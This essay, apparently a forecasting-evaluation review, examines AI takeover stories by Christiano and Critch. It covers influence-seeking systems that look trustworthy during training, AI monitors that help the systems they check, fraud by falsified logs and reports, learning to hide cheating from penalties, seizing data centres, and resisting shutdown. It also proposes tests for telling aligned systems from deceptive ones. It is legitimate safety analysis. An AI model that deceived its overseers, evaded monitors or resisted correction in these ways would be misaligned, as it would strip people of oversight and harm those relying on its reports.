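Christiano thought the gap between the two would be smaller, because developers want systems that do well on the expensive evaluations and will design their training to achieve that. They could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also pointed out that training on tasks lasting from one second to one month already spans about six orders of magnitude, and extending it to two years adds only about one more.

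More fundamentally, he thought that easy-to-get and hard-to-get feedback were the same kind of thing, while "what we really want" was a different kind that people could hardly define. He asked Ngo to imagine training a system on ratings people give a week later and checking it against ratings they give a year later, when the ratings that matter are those given a hundred years later. Even in that unusually favourable case, he saw a significant chance that the system would pass the one-year check but not keep working indefinitely.

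Ngo predicted a better result. He thought that developers would train AI systems to follow a wide range of instructions, and that the systems would learn to follow new instructions over longer periods. A system trained to lower crime figures over a few minutes learns almost nothing about lowering them over ten years, because the two tasks have so little in common. But it can practise following instructions on every task. Text and simulated tasks would supply enough examples to teach it what an instruction means, and a system that follows instructions has no strong reason to prefer measurable goals.

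Ngo also made an argument based on what a system sees during training. It receives instructions, and it may ask the person giving them what they mean, but developers can keep the reward hidden from it. He thought the system would therefore more naturally form goals about human intentions than about scores. A system that fooled people would sometimes score higher, but for most of its training it wouldn't be good enough at fooling them for this to matter.

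Christiano objected that a system could learn to "do things that the instruction-giver would rate highly" instead of to "follow instructions", since it could practise either on every task. When the two require different behaviour during training, the first earns the higher score. He also thought that models in 2021 were already starting to respond to quirks in how people rated them, which suggested that they could learn about the rating process even if they never saw a reward.

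The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the person giving the ratings can tell good work from bad. A short poem written on request doesn't reveal which motive a system has. But if the system writes a long report that its reader can't check, one motive would lead to an accurate report and the other to a convincing one. Ordinary obedience, including flattering someone who plainly asked for flattery, is therefore weak evidence for Ngo's prediction over Christiano's. Cases where a system could get a high rating by doing something other than what the person asked are more useful. Even these are hard to use over long periods, and Christiano worried that developers couldn't test which techniques produced the better motive, because both would look good for a long time.

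Christiano and Ngo disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano was unsure whether they differed much about the probabilities. He usually argued that people had at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting well-behaved systems if they really tried, but he was equally happy to argue that the chance was at most 50% or 75%. Ngo ended up much more sympathetic to Part I than he had been when he thought it was about narrow AI. He had never claimed that his argument ruled out AI risk in general, and he thought developers might also end up rewarding influence-seeking behaviour.

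### Claims and conditions

All of Christiano's claims below also assume that people have failed to solve intent alignment. Only Ngo's prediction is about how they might succeed.

| Claim | Made by | Condition | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI widens the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals | Christiano | Developers choose systems by trial and error | From the start |
| People fix failing proxies | Christiano | People can still recognise the failures and work out a remedy | Early, "for a while" |
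| People get richer | Christiano | Society uses AI broadly | Early, "for a while" |
| Informed people disagree about whether things are going well | Christiano | Short-term harms resemble familiar ones, such as lobbying | No date; begins while people are getting richer |
| Institutions mostly manipulate the people they serve | Christiano | AI systems understand the world in detail and do much of the institutions' work | "Eventually" |
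| Fixing proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning | Christiano | The world has become too complex for people to follow | After a period of successful fixes |
| Large-scale correction meets resistance | Christiano | Millions of AI systems pursue simple goals | "Eventually" |
| Humans permanently lose influence over society's direction | Christiano | AI systems seek power (his later clarification); AI is "responsible for" a very large share of the economy (Clarke's reading) | Before explosive growth makes the loss obvious |
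| AI systems learn to follow new instructions over longer periods | Ngo | Developers train them on a wide range of instructions | No date |

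## What the 2019 story about influence-seeking systems predicted

The permanent loss of control in Part I depends on AI systems that seek power, and Part II of *What failure looks like* explains where such systems might come from. Christiano made claims about how often training would produce them, how they would behave at first, and how the story would end. He said he was unsure how often they would arise, although the rest of Part II depends on it.

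### How training could select for influence

Christiano started with examples from outside AI: organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. All of them tend to increase their own influence, so they can come to dominate a large system unless something competes with or suppresses them.

He thought machine learning could produce the same kind of pattern. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and he expected that some of them would eventually understand the world in detail. A policy with that understanding that sought influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

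Suppose a company trains an AI system to run warehouses. One version aims to deliver parcels on time. Another aims to control as many warehouses as it can, and delivers on time because it predicts that the company will then give it more of them. The company can't tell the two apart by their scores. Part II is a story about inner alignment because a better measure wouldn't solve this problem. The second version would score well even on a perfect measure of good logistics.

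In a comment on *What failure looks like*, John Maxwell described an AI system that played a boat-racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He asked why, if influence is so useful, the system didn't finish the race so that its makers would trust it and leave the game running. Christiano replied that he worried mostly about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system because training selects for it, rather than about systems that are given a goal and work out that influence would help them reach it. The boat is a poor test of this because a system that has no information about its makers can't work out that their trust would be useful.

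Christiano didn't think the argument depended on the details of modern training, since engineers who improved an automated company by trial and error could run into the same problem. He thought avoiding "end-to-end optimization" (roughly, training a whole system against one final score) might help, because people would then understand more of the reasoning that emerged.

### How often such systems would arise

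Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies compared with policies that simply pursue the intended goal.

He was worried because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a much narrower target. He was partly reassured because training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if it still understood the goal imperfectly by then, seeking slightly more influence would raise its score just as well as understanding the goal slightly better.

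Jan Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than doing the job straightforwardly, in which case developers could partly suppress it by penalising the extra computation. The power-seeking warehouse system, for example, has to work out both what the company wants and how to gain power. Kulveit didn't know whether the penalty would still work for much more capable systems.

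Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that developers would get it almost every time even if they made a really concerted effort to avoid it. His view is therefore compatible with developers trying hard and rarely producing influence-seeking systems. It would count against his view if developers took no special care, trained many systems that understood the world in detail, and never got an influence-seeking one.

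In December 2021 Christiano told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the route to bad motives in Part II was "radically more speculative" than another, in which a system wants the signal that it is doing well. In his example, a logistics system falsifies its delivery times, and the developers find out and add the episode to the training data as a mistake. The system might learn to concentrate on logistics, or it might learn that the next time it falsifies the figures, it must stop any correction from reaching the data centre. Christiano thought both routes led to basically the same outcome, so doubts about Part II didn't make him much less worried about misaligned AI.

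### Why screening and monitoring could fail

Christiano argued that if people, as a precaution, give responsibility only to systems that seem trustworthy, then seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. If a bank promotes the AI systems with the cleanest audit records, it promotes the honest ones along with any that are good at passing audits. He thought careless tests could make things worse, because an influence-seeking system would work hard to game whatever standard people applied.

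People could also monitor the systems after deploying them. Christiano called such efforts "immune systems" and argued that they work only while the overseer has some advantage in knowledge over the systems it is trying to suppress. Once influence-seeking systems can outthink the overseer, they can avoid detection and perhaps even take over the monitoring. If AI becomes more sophisticated than humans, the monitors will have to be AI as well, and their training could make them seek influence too.

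Part I has a similar problem with using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the monitor there is only pursuing a bad score. In Part II, the monitor may have aims of its own and could gain by helping the systems it monitors.

Tobias Baumann pointed out in the comments that people and companies also seek influence, and that societies usually keep them in check to some degree. That is a good reason to expect monitoring to work for a while. But a regulator can understand a company's accounts, and a rival company can hire equally clever people. Christiano's prediction is about a time when human overseers can no longer match AI systems in these ways, so successful monitoring before then is weak evidence against it.

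### The early period

Christiano expected that influence-seeking systems would at first be useful and look as harmless as possible. They might provide services that made money for themselves and their owners, give sensible policy advice so that more people would consult them, or help people feel happy. The problems of Part I would continue in the meantime.

He also expected people to know about the danger. He wrote that there would "likely be a general understanding of this dynamic", but that people would struggle to say how large the risk was and reducing it might be expensive. Six months after the post, Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported his view that people who weren't worried yet might become worried as AI approached human level. Two years later he imagined many people being vaguely concerned about AI systems failing together, but not knowing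 what to do. Each developer could argue that if it held back, someone worse would go ahead.

Public alarm about AI and a large research field devoted to the problem therefore don't count against Part II. If influence-seeking systems took everyone by surprise, that would better fit the older picture of AI catastrophe that Christiano was arguing against.

Paul Christiano thought society might not respond until it had a clear warning shot, and that catching small failures early could mean no medium-sized warning ever came. For example, each time developers catch a system stealing, they can train or select against that behaviour. This leaves the honest systems, along with any that are patient enough not to steal while they might be caught.

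A year after the post, Kokotajlo (2020) set a much higher bar in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* He asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the sceptics among governments, AI researchers and other relevant people. One example was an AI system that tried to take over the world but got only as far as North Korea. He doubted this would happen, because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but not to succeed, and those few would probably realise they would fail and wait.

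The first answer in Kokotajlo's thread appears to be Christiano's. Its writer expected plenty of large failures that looked like malice, followed by attempts to cover them up. AI employees would embezzle, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. Such cases would be rare relative to the number of systems, but some would make headlines. The writer saw perhaps a 10–20% chance that all the systems would want to take over the world, in which case the only frightening event would be a failed takeover. The writer thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate the other failures until only patient, treacherous systems were left.

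If Christiano wrote the prediction of plenty of embezzlement, he expected more visible trouble than the "may" in his 2019 post suggests. If AI employees handled money for a decade with little embezzlement, that would barely count against the post but would count much more heavily against the prediction.

### Failure across many systems

The ending of Christiano's story begins when society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, an influence-seeking system risks losing its position if it misbehaves, but afterward it may gain more by controlling what comes next than by continuing to cooperate.

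Christiano thought an unrecoverable failure of automated systems would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that would be the first time recovery was impossible. A few systems would go wrong in response to a local shock and make it worse. More systems would then face conditions unlike those they had trained in, and start failing too. Frightened people would also make mistakes as ordinary incentives broke down.

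Some of these systems would fail because they were confused and others because they had something to gain. Christiano wrote that the result might be hard to distinguish, from the outside, from an ordinary breakdown or a conflict between humans. But powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them, so a cascade of faulty trading programs that engineers switched off the next morning would not fit his prediction.

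The change could also happen without any disaster. Generals might give an order, find that their automated army ignored it, and then realize they needed the same machines to respond. Christiano later told Carl Shulman that he still considered this description accurate, but that "lots of obvious destruction", his phrase for the more violent ending, was an understatement. He considered robot armies important to Part II, but expected humans to lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there were easier ways to fail than losing a clean war.

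Christiano said the real problem was that influence-seeking systems would eventually come into conflict with humans, whereas Vox had described the danger partly as AI systems getting worse at their intended jobs. So poor work by an AI system is not by itself evidence for Part II.

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2019, Zack Davis described Part II as the classic "treacherous turn" happening piecemeal across society. In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Part II describes many systems doing this, rather than the single system of older stories. Another reviewer, niplav, called it a "collective treacherous turn" but was more sceptical, because systems of very different ability would have to coordinate. Each would have a reason to act before its rivals, and early attempts would alert humans.

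The label fits the post well, although Christiano didn't use it there. A shared shock could give each system a reason to defect at about the same time, and he didn't say they would need to agree on a plan.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police one another. He added that society might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that in China's Warlord Era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong coordination. Dai thought today's leaders hold back mainly because they don't see how a coup would advance their aims, but that AI systems might see a benefit, for instance if they expected humans to try to take back lost influence.

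Ngo replied that the key issue was whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. This condition for the ending is more definite than the one in Christiano's post, and an AI system that runs a single firm is far from meeting it.

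### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

An AI bookkeeper that has kept honest accounts for a year may be well aligned, or it may be seeking influence and waiting. A likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another, measures how much the clean record helps to decide between them. If a well-aligned bookkeeper would have a clean year 99% of the time and an influence-seeking one 97% of the time, the ratio is about 1.02. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the bookkeeper was seeking influence should now lower that to about 9.8%.

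Further clean years may add even less evidence, since a system that had a reason to behave well last year usually has the same reason this year. The firm would learn more from an observation that the two explanations don't both predict. Suppose it convinces the bookkeeper that nobody will check one account. Suppose also that an influence-seeking system would steal from that account 40% of the time, and a well-aligned one 1% of the time. A theft would raise the 10% suspicion to about 82%. No theft would lower it to about 6%, a much bigger change than a year of honest books produced.

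Christiano's post implies some of the observations that could separate the two explanations, but not all of them.

| Observation | Does the 2019 post imply it? |
|---|---|
| A system behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching | Yes, indirectly: influence-seeking systems try to avoid detection, but Christiano described no such test |
| Researchers find a hidden aim inside a system | Only in part: such aims must exist, but he didn't predict that anyone could find them |
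| A system seizes resources or resists shutdown after people catch it | Yes, as something that "may" happen |
| An AI monitor helps the systems it is supposed to check | Yes, as a possibility once they can outthink it |
| A system stops cooperating when its developers are about to replace it | Not directly, but it follows from his argument about incentives |
| Systems with good records turn on people during a crisis | Yes, as the ending |

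Researchers have tried the first two on recent models, and both are harder than they look. A system that recognises a test will behave well whatever its motives, which brings the likelihood ratio back to nearly 1. A system that misbehaves when unobserved may only want high scores, as in Part I, and so make no effort when nobody is scoring it. Crude cheating that is likely to be caught is a reason to doubt that a system is patiently seeking influence.

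Looking inside a system depends less on fooling it, but researchers still need to understand its reasoning better than the system can disguise it. A search that finds no hidden aims is reassuring only if the same method reliably finds hidden aims that researchers have deliberately trained into other systems.

In his discussion with Filan, Christiano accepted that misaligned systems would try to look aligned, which could cut off much of the evidence, but he wasn't persuaded that people would never see any. He thought some systems might act early for a small gain, such as an island in the Caribbean, instead of waiting for a chance at much more. He was more worried that people would see such a case, fix that particular fault and carry on.

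## What Christiano's 2021 story of an automated economy predicted

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people respond to warnings as Christiano worried they would, by fixing each fault and carrying on. The AI systems try to produce results that people will approve of, rather than hiding some other purpose as the systems in Part II of the 2019 post do. For a long time, the best way to get that approval is to do the job well.

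### The order of events

The events in Christiano's story have a clear order, but he gave no dates. Each stage depends on what AI can do and what people can still check.

| Stage | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and helps write code and design new AI | People make a lot of money and can still follow what is going on |
| Judging by results | AI's designs and forecasts are too complex for people to evaluate | Owners look at profits, sales and war-game results; early failures appear along the way |
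| Correction | People eventually discover the failures | Developers add penalties and sensors, and the failures stop |
| Automated monitoring | AI builds and runs the sensors, audits and law enforcement | People are safe but don't understand why |
| Loss of control | AI can defeat every check without leaving a trace | Reports look perfect while people are dead or powerless |

During the boom, a company can train a system to produce factory designs that look good to its engineers. This stops working when no engineer understands what the robots in the factory are doing or why. Investors have the same trouble judging advice that rests on strange forecasts of the economy six months ahead, so they can only check whether the numbers in their accounts go up.

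In the story, no human can judge a machine's design, whereas today a car maker's engineers can judge a gearbox design even if most of its shareholders can't. The story's academics study machines that AI designed instead of contributing designs of their own, and its human chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points.

People could still shut everything down at this point, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Life is also improving, so the harm isn't clear. When a reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt, Christiano agreed that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster. The story therefore doesn't commit him to the view that countries can't agree to stop.

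### Three early failures

Three of the failures happen before people lose the ability to check, so they are the easiest part of the story to test.

In one example from the story, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The client's balance rises, but they can't withdraw anything. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, and people with bad AI advisers lose a lot of money.

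In another failure, an automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. Its fourth-quarter report looks great but doesn't correspond to any revenue. In the last, a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as false messages from the city make everything look fine.

In the comments, Christiano explained that the systems behind the Ponzi scheme and the false earnings understand that customers will be unhappy when they find out months later, and go ahead anyway. An AI adviser that fell for a swindle would therefore not count as this kind of failure. He called these failures representative examples of a broader class of "alignment warning shots", so a scorer should look for any system that produces results that look good by a method it can tell its user would reject.

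The adviser's failure requires control of someone's money, and the factory's requires auditors who will go along with it. The drones' failure can occur in a simulation alone, so researchers could look for that kind of failure long before any army depended on AI.

If no such failures ever appeared, that would count against this story, but less against the broader worry behind it. A system that could plan years ahead might realise from the start that people would uncover a fraud, and so never attempt one while people could still uncover it.

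### Why the fixes work, and what they may teach

Christiano wrote that these problems are not hard to fix. People often discover fraud eventually, so developers can wait and then apply a large penalty. If someone later corrects an audit, developers score the factory on the corrected figures and penalise it as well. The army checks on the city with satellites instead of relying only on messages. There is also enough data on past fraud for AI systems to learn the general idea.

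Developers then add more protection. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that if someone tampered with one, a hundred others would record it.

The improvement is real while people can still find out what happened, because the safest way to avoid a penalty for fraud is then not to commit any. But Christiano described the systems as learning to take "actions that won't be eventually recognized as fraud", which differs from learning to be honest because it allows fraud that nobody will discover.

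The difference shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose cheating gains a system 1 point if nobody finds out and costs it 19 points if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 19 = 1 − 20p

A system that maximizes only its score will cheat whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below 5%. Raising the penalty to 99 points lowers that threshold to 1%. Adding sensors raises p for every trick their designers thought of. But neither change deters the system from a trick it correctly predicts nobody will ever discover.

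A system that cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught behaves like an honest one whenever cheating would probably be discovered, so penalties for discovered cheating can't separate the two. When cheating stays hidden, the dishonest system scores higher, so training favours it.

Christiano's example of a logistics system that falsifies its delivery times shows the same risk, since a penalty might teach the system to be honest or to block the next correction. In a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said it was very unclear which of these training would produce, but the talk came after the 2021 cut-off and so counts as a later statement. A coder should therefore record the claim as "penalties may teach concealment" rather than "penalties will teach concealment".

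In the same talk, Christiano listed increasingly ambitious ways to cheat, from flattering people and fooling simple tests to falsifying logs and replacing the software that people use to inspect a server. He thought systems would be caught cheating in some of the smaller ways, learn that people respond by looking harder, and then either stop cheating or cheat only when they predicted that they wouldn't be caught. He didn't expect them to move steadily up the list, because cheating that people discover and punish is a mistake even for a system that pursues only a high score.

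A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that a fix has worked. A better test would use a check that plays no part in training. For example, developers could penalise every false log that their usual monitor catches, while another team secretly examines a sample of logs by a different method. Suppose the monitor then detects 90% less cheating. If the secret sample shows the same fall, the system has probably learned to stop cheating. If the sample shows hardly any fall, the system has learned which false logs the monitor catches. This test works only as long as the second team can recognise a false log.

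### The claim that careless training leads to betrayal

Christiano also claimed that, without such precautions, a deployed "sloppily-trained" system "will immediately sell you out in order to get a good training reward". In the story, everyone knows this and nobody deploys such systems any more. The memory still frightens people, especially in the defence establishment and among AI safety researchers, because they haven't yet seen what automated armies would do in a real war.

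The passage contains separate claims about machines and people. Carelessly trained systems betray their users, people generally know it, and companies stop deploying them. If such systems betrayed their users but companies kept selling them, Christiano would have been right about the machines and too optimistic about the companies. That error wouldn't be surprising, since he deliberately made the society in his story more competent than he expected the real one to be.

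"Sloppily-trained" needs a definition before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise, someone could judge whether a system was sloppily trained by whether it betrayed its user, and no evidence could disprove the claim. One reasonable definition is that a system is sloppily trained if its developers trained it using a score they knew it could raise by misleading its user, and didn't later check for deception.

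### When AI does the monitoring

In Christiano's story, people keep correcting problems for some time, even as the problems become much larger. At one point drones can do harm that nobody can trace to a person or company, which would expose cities without good automated defences to theft, kidnapping and extortion. It never gets that bad, because people work very hard on the problem beforehand. New rules and surveillance make attacks traceable, and every AI system learns to avoid harm that someone could trace to it. Nobody is dying, so people can tell that the rules work without understanding how.

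Eventually people can check a report only by asking another machine. If they take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots and can't tell whether it was making widgets or weapons. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way humans would understand. For a while, AI watchdogs give useful warnings and people act on them, but in the end nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones.

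One reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the danger. Christiano answered that people would already have trained systems to explain risks to them, so the story requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. He thought AI would more likely have enough time to help solve alignment, or to help society change course, before events became that hard to understand.

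At the end of the story, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. None of this appears in any report. People see no failed attempt beforehand, because the forecasts would have revealed it and people would have prevented it.

Someone living through this last stage would see the same excellent reports as someone in a world where everything had gone well, so the ending is nearly impossible to test directly. It is more useful to test the earlier prediction that people will lose every independent way of checking what AI reports to them.

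### The versions Christiano set aside

At the end of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano described other ways events could go. A system might optimize for its own training signal, meaning the data used to train a copy of itself. It could take over the computers it runs on and give itself perfect scores, without having to capture every camera in the world.

A system might also have an unrelated goal, as in Part II of the 2019 post. It would then only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled, and wouldn't need to keep the cameras showing good news.

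In both versions, failure would usually come earlier than in Christiano's main version, and adding sensors would do much less to prevent it, although he thought there would be more technical ways to avoid it. He expected some researchers, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find the main version very implausible for this reason.

The remaining version is messier. AI fraud appears early, and the means of correcting it break down as civilisation collapses. Early fraud would contradict the main story but fit Christiano's wider view, so anyone scoring the predictions has to choose which of the two to test.

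To use invented numbers, someone who holds the wider view might give the orderly story a weight of 25% and the messy world 75%. If they put the probability of uncontrolled AI fraud within some period at 5% in the orderly story and 60% in the messy world, their overall probability is about 46%. A rival who thinks people will keep AI under control puts it at 10%. Compared with the rival's view, the fraud would be evidence against the orderly story, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, but evidence for the wider view, with a ratio of about 4.6.

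The wider view must also lose credit if the fraud doesn't happen. The probability of no fraud is about 54% under the wider view and 90% under the rival, a ratio of about 0.6. If a scorer credits Christiano for disorder because it fits his wider view, and for order because it fits his main story, neither result can count against him.

### Whether each machine is misaligned

Critch asked in the comments whether "outer alignment failure" referred to the whole ecosystem of machines or to each machine individually. He suspected that confusion about the term led people to expect too much from technical solutions to alignment.

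Christiano replied that "every single machine in the story is misaligned". Each one searches for a plan whose outcome humans will judge good in hindsight, and none of them aims to give humans what they want. The machines all achieve their goals. He added that the story was not about helpful machines whose interactions keep them from helping.

Christiano considered the machines in his story misaligned because they do things they can easily tell their operators don't want. The AI watchdogs frighten or reassure people on request, whereas aligned ones would honestly explain the risks. The machines that build the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses for attackers who will help keep up the appearance of safety.

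A large fraud requires many AI systems, but Christiano thought that individual systems would still be trying to deceive. For example, a system might compare many possible financial statements and choose the one most likely to distract an auditor. He concluded that people could prevent such outcomes by changing the motives of individual systems.

Christiano was less confident about what the machines' motives would be. He called the assumption that they learn natural extensions of their training objectives "one of the least realistic parts of this story". But he thought that even if they learned something quite different, the failure would still happen because individual systems were trying to bring it about.

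An AI fraud resembles Christiano's story if investigators find that a system knowingly deceived its operator. Large losses alone aren't enough, because they can also result from interactions between systems that were each honestly trying to help their own operators.

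## What Critch's multi-agent stories predicted

Christiano called Critch's post "similar in many ways" to *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In both, automated companies make people rich, and then people lose control of them. Christiano attributed this to the motives of individual machines, while Critch attributed it to the pressure on all the machines and companies and thought the result would depend little on which of them took part.

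### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch illustrates a RAAP with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the walkers can change places, with whoever is in front doing most of the route-finding, and the group still reaches the same restaurant.

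Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the rules for everyone. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone.

Critch expected any process this persistent to have a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. A thermostat is a simple example. If someone opens a window, the heating comes on and returns the room to its old temperature. Competition can do the same for production. If one company slows down, faster rivals take its customers, and total output hardly changes. Someone who finds the loop can predict roughly where the process is heading without knowing who will do what.

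Critch advised against treating these processes as agents with aims, and he didn't think all of them were bad. He endorsed a proposal for firms to compete to supply good regulation of AI, because that process also wouldn't depend on any one firm to keep going.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story is the Production Web. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that the software can supervise their staff directly and even settle staff conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind.

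The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction, property and utilities. New factories can build almost anything with robots. Together these companies can operate without outside input, and within a few years nearly all their human workers have left with generous retirement packages. The companies can loosely be described as maximising production, but their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters set during early training.

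Goods become very cheap. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Suing is also hard, because competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off, and they seem to be doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories, which are well defended.

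Version 1b starts with software that writes code from engineers' instructions. It replaces engineers at many levels, and some companies use it to build automated negotiators. Software that manages whole companies comes later. The rest of the story is the same.

In version 1c, some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business. Regulators demand more detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but no government can find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

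Version 1d spans just over a year. A fictional company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to create decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which in this story are software-run bodies that arrange deals and take a cut. By day 90, many of them can predict how human institutions will behave and work out private information. One sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true stories that make companies more willing to deal with DAOs. A rich DAO then gives away houses, first 10,000 a day and later 100,000, and most people are delighted.

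Early in the second year, DAOs arrange for every nuclear power to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day. If no factory ran out of materials, one would become about 60 million in ten days.

### The Flash War

In the Flash War, a much shorter story, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version, the detection systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers have public instructions to retaliate when a system reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and everyone dies.

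Keeping humans involved doesn't help here, because their only job is to act on the alarm. Critch accepted that the war could count as an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he thought the accident was deadly only because the countries distrusted each other, relied on threats and had no way to de-escalate.

The story applies to countries that have committed to retaliating when a machine reports an attack, so peace between countries whose leaders still check such reports themselves is very weak evidence against it. Better evidence would be repeated false alarms in which officers held back despite standing orders to retaliate.

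### What the versions share

Only the elements common to all four versions of the Production Web count as Critch's prediction. The collapse of every digital currency, for instance, would barely weaken his argument.

The claims below appear in some form in every version, though version 1d puts less emphasis on ordinary companies falling behind, because the DAOs make deals with almost all of them. Each claim should be expected to hold only once AI reaches a certain level of capability.

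| Shared claim | What AI must be able to do first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that don't automate fall behind | Make most business decisions, or do most engineering, faster and more cheaply than people | Firms that hold back keep their profits and market share for years against similar firms that automate |
| Human roles shrink | Do nearly all of a firm's work, including physical work | The most automated firms still need as many people, and as many human approvals, for each unit of output |
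| Regulators lose track | Negotiate and trade between firms faster than people can follow | Investigators can still reconstruct a random sample of deals between automated firms, at no greater cost than before |
| Stopping becomes too costly | Supply most of what people need to live | A government suspends automated firms in an essential industry, and other suppliers soon fill the gap |

The first of these measurements could overstate the effect of automation, because well-run firms may automate early and also do well for other reasons. A fairer comparison would use firms that held off automating for a reason unrelated to how well they were run, such as a local law.

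A reviewer on LessWrong thought Critch's stories assumed too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the stories could answer most of these objections. Still, the objections mean that if old-fashioned firms survive for a few years, their survival would be weak evidence against the first claim.

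In *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, SammyDMartin and Clarke (2021) thought the Production Web needed stronger competitive pressure than Christiano's stories of gradual failure. Machines pursuing crude production targets rather than human approval should cause more visible accidents along the way, so people would need stronger reasons to keep using them. If companies regularly withdrew profitable systems after such accidents, the pressure would be weaker than Critch's story requires.

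Every version of the Production Web has low prices and satisfied customers until late in the story, so neither is evidence against any of these claims.

### Why coding assistants earn version 1b little credit

Coding assistants arrived before software that could run whole companies, as in version 1b. Critch also published version 1a, which had the opposite order, and wrote that competition would lead to the same outcome either way, so the actual order shouldn't count for or against him.

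A likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Suppose someone thinks engineering is easier to automate than management, because a computer can test whether code works, and so gives coding assistants an 80% chance of coming first. Nothing in Critch's theory changes that estimate, so the chance is 80% whether or not competition will eventually push humans out. The ratio is therefore 1, and the fact that coding assistants came first doesn't help to decide between the two possibilities.

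In the later steps of version 1b, companies that write code the old way lose business because of it, and automated companies start trading mostly with one another. These steps would be more informative than the popularity of a coding assistant, which could become popular without either of them ever happening.

### Unemployment and lost bargaining power

Critch had described a similar economy nine months earlier with David Krueger, another AI researcher, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They warned of "economic displacement of humans", in which AI gradually replaces human workers until machines do most of the trading and consuming. They called this bleak but not yet a threat to human survival.

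The threat arises if the machines stop needing people. In one example, idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient and transparent. Later corporations move into mining, oil and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. If a group of these corporations could maintain and expand an economy on its own, humans would have nothing to offer in exchange for being kept alive.

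Critch and Krueger argued that such an economy could be "prepotent", their term for AI technology that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to. Machines can work under the sea or on Mars, but humans need a narrow range of temperatures, clean water and breathable air. The economy's expansion would therefore probably make the Earth unliveable as a side effect, unless the leading corporations coordinated to protect people for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

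High unemployment is therefore a poor test of this argument. Half of a country's workers could lose their jobs while its factories still depended on human miners, electricians and truck drivers, who could stop work if things went badly. Many people could also keep their jobs in offices and restaurants after the machines could run without human help. A better test would be how long automated firms could keep running if they bought nothing from humans or human-run firms.

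Critch and Krueger did not forecast that this would happen. They gave one encouraging and one discouraging precedent for how well people would manage many powerful AI systems. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, but competing trading programs helped cause the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. They declined to say which precedent was the better guide, and argued only that it would be wise to prepare.

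### Could an aligned firm compete?

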